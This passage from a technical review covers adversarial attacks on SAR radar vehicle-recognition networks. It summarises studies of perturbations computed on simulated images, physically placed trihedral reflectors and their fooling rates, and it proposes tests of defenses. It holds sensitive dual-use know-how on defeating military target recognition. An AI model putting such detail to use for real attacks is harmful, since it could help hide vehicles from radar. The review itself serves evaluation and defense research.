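A tester cannot tell such a defense from one that recognizes the vehicle better by robust accuracy alone. The tester could replace the ground around each vehicle with ground from another class, repeat the attack, and compare accuracy under attack with clean accuracy on the same altered images. Shaya cites an MSTAR experiment in which swapping the ground reduced clean accuracy to between 50% and 60%. Nobody seems to have published the accuracy of a defended network under attack with the ground swapped.

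### Attacks computed on simulated images

In most transfer tests on SAR images, the attacker trains a substitute network on the same kind of data as the defender. A real opponent may have no measured images from the defender's radar, but can simulate images of its own vehicles. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested how much this difference matters in *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*.

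Peng and colleagues used SAMPLE, a set of 1,345 pairs of measured and simulated images of ten vehicle types. The attacker trained a substitute model on the simulated images and computed every perturbation on them. The researchers then added each perturbation to the matching measured image and tested eleven undefended networks, trained on measured images, on the result. The table gives the average success rate of PGD, in percent, with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

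| Attacker's network | Trained on measured images | Trained on simulated images | Simulated images, with enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 51.9 | 25.0 | 47.4 |
| ResNet-34 | 49.6 | 17.6 | 46.1 |
| ConvNeXt | 53.4 | 39.0 | 52.7 |

Without measured data, the attack loses between a quarter and two thirds of its success. The last column shows that the attacker can recover most of this loss without access to the defender's data or networks. The enhancement first fine-tunes the substitute network so that its gradient keeps nearly the same direction when random noise is added to a simulated image. The noise stands in for the unknown differences between simulation and measurement. The enhancement then smooths the network's activation function and adjusts the weight of its internal shortcuts, again to keep the gradient directions stable.

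A network that produces better attacks can be a worse classifier. ResNet-18 recognized 66% of the measured images before the enhancement and an average of 47% over five runs afterwards. A defender therefore can't assume that an attacker with poor simulations is harmless.

The success rates may understate how often the attacks would succeed against a network in use, because the attacks used images from the eleven networks' own training set, where classifiers tend to be more confident. Other conditions favored the attacker, since each simulated image matched its measured partner in viewing angle and the perturbation budget was twice the 8/255 common in tests of adversarial training. SAMPLE also covers only azimuths from 10° to 80° and elevations from 14° to 17°, and it contains no variants of any vehicle. According to the 2020 survey, it may also share MSTAR's background problem.

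Fooling rates are lower for reflectors. Peng and colleagues used a ResNet-18 trained on simulated images to compute three scatterers per image. They added these simulated scatterers to 100 measured images, and the resulting images fooled four networks 26% of the time on average, and 35% after the enhancement.

### How realistic the reflectors are

*SAR-PATT* (2024) tests its "physical world" attack in RaySAR, a simulator that traces radar rays through a three-dimensional scene. The researchers added simulated images of a car, a jeep and a van to MSTAR. Their attack first looks for changes to the brightness of individual scattering points. It then finds the triangles on the vehicle's surface model that produce those points and adjusts how strongly each triangle scatters the beam. The researchers did not build the absorbers and reflectors that would be needed to weaken or strengthen the scattering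 from a real vehicle's surfaces.

After the changes had passed through the simulator, the average fooling rate over six networks was 97.9% for the car and 67.0% for the jeep. The researchers link the difference to the surface models, since the car's has the most triangles and the jeep's has the fewest. The success rate thus depends partly on the number of triangles in the model, a property that real vehicles don't have.

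The paper tested five viewing angles between 19° and 27° and found little change. It calls these azimuths, but they may be elevation angles, because the vehicles also turned through a full circle at each setting. The paper leaves designing a single attack for multiple views to future work, so the result is weak evidence that one modified vehicle would fool a radar from all sides.

Lemeire and colleagues address that problem in *SAIPAS* by simulating trihedral reflectors with 30 cm edges. Each reflector has a fixed position and orientation, and the program calculates how its echo changes with the radar's direction. The clean vehicle images are real measurements from MSTAR, but the reflectors are simulated. The table gives average fooling rates against A-ConvNet, in percent.

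| What the attacker knows about the viewing angle | Reflectors | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact angle | 1 | 99.2 |
| Angle to within 45° | 1 | 47.3 |
| Nothing | 3 | 40.7 |
| Nothing | 4 | 69.1 |
| Nothing | 8 | 82.2 |
| Nothing, reflectors placed at random | 4 | 7.4 |

In the first row, each reflector is tested on the same image used to place it, which is the situation most earlier reflector attacks assume. A single reflector succeeds half as often when the attacker knows the angle only approximately. The last row shows that a few extra bright points do little harm to the classifier unless someone has chosen their positions.

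MSTAR images have no absolute scale, so Lemeire and colleagues had to assume how bright the reflectors would be. They set the peak of a reflector seen head-on to half the average maximum of the targets. A reflector's amplitude grows with the square of its edge length, so edges of 42 cm would double the amplitude. The choice matters because even a slightly higher brightness limit made a single scatterer much more effective in the 2022 simulation by Peng and colleagues.

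According to Lemeire and colleagues, the model of a single reflector agrees well with laboratory measurements, but the simulation leaves out echoes that bounce between the hull and a reflector. It also includes echoes from reflectors that the turret would hide, which makes the attack look stronger than it would be. The program may choose a position that blocks a hatch or a sensor, and it assumes that the crew mounts every reflector exactly as planned.

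### Several angles, several passes, other radars

A test of a defense at new angles must first measure clean accuracy, which may already be poor. On ATRNet-STAR, Shaya kept the amount of training data fixed and found average accuracies of 57%, 39% and 26% when the nearest training image was 15°, 30° and 45° away in depression angle. MSTAR is of limited use for such a test because only three of its ten classes have images at depression angles of 30° and 45°.

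Missing angles can also produce errors that look like the result of an attack. In one of Shaya's experiments, 30 classes had training images at the test angle and ten had only images from 45° away. The network correctly classified 9.0% of the images from those ten classes and mislabeled 89.5% as one of the other 30. A tester who reports only accuracy under attack would count such errors against the defense, even though no attack caused them.

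A simple vote over several passes of the same vehicle helps only when the attack usually fails, and can lower accuracy when it usually succeeds. If four reflectors fool the classifier on each image independently 69.1% of the time, the right class wins at least two of three votes only 23% of the time, compared with 31% for a single image. Passes from different sides still make the attacker's task harder, because a single trihedral covers only about 90°. Brignac and colleagues also vote over views, but their model generates all of them from one image, so a false echo in that image can influence every vote.

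Data from a second radar would test a different assumption, made by Lemeire and colleagues, that the attacker knows the radar's technical specifications. ATRNet-STAR could be used for a first test because it has images in X and Ku band and four polarizations. In published work, none of the defenses discussed so far has been tested under attack on this dataset.

Nobody seems to have tested a defense on measured images of a vehicle carrying adversarial reflectors, and Lemeire and colleagues know of no validated flight test of the attack. Such an experiment could start with one vehicle, four reflectors and an airborne radar. The aircraft would image the vehicle from several sides without reflectors, with reflectors in random positions, and with reflectors in the positions calculated in the simulation. The random positions would show whether the classifier fails only when the reflectors are in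 the calculated positions or cannot cope with new equipment on a vehicle in general. Repeating the flights after the crew removed and remounted the reflectors would show how precisely they must be placed, and moving the vehicle to other ground would show how much the defense relied on the first site.
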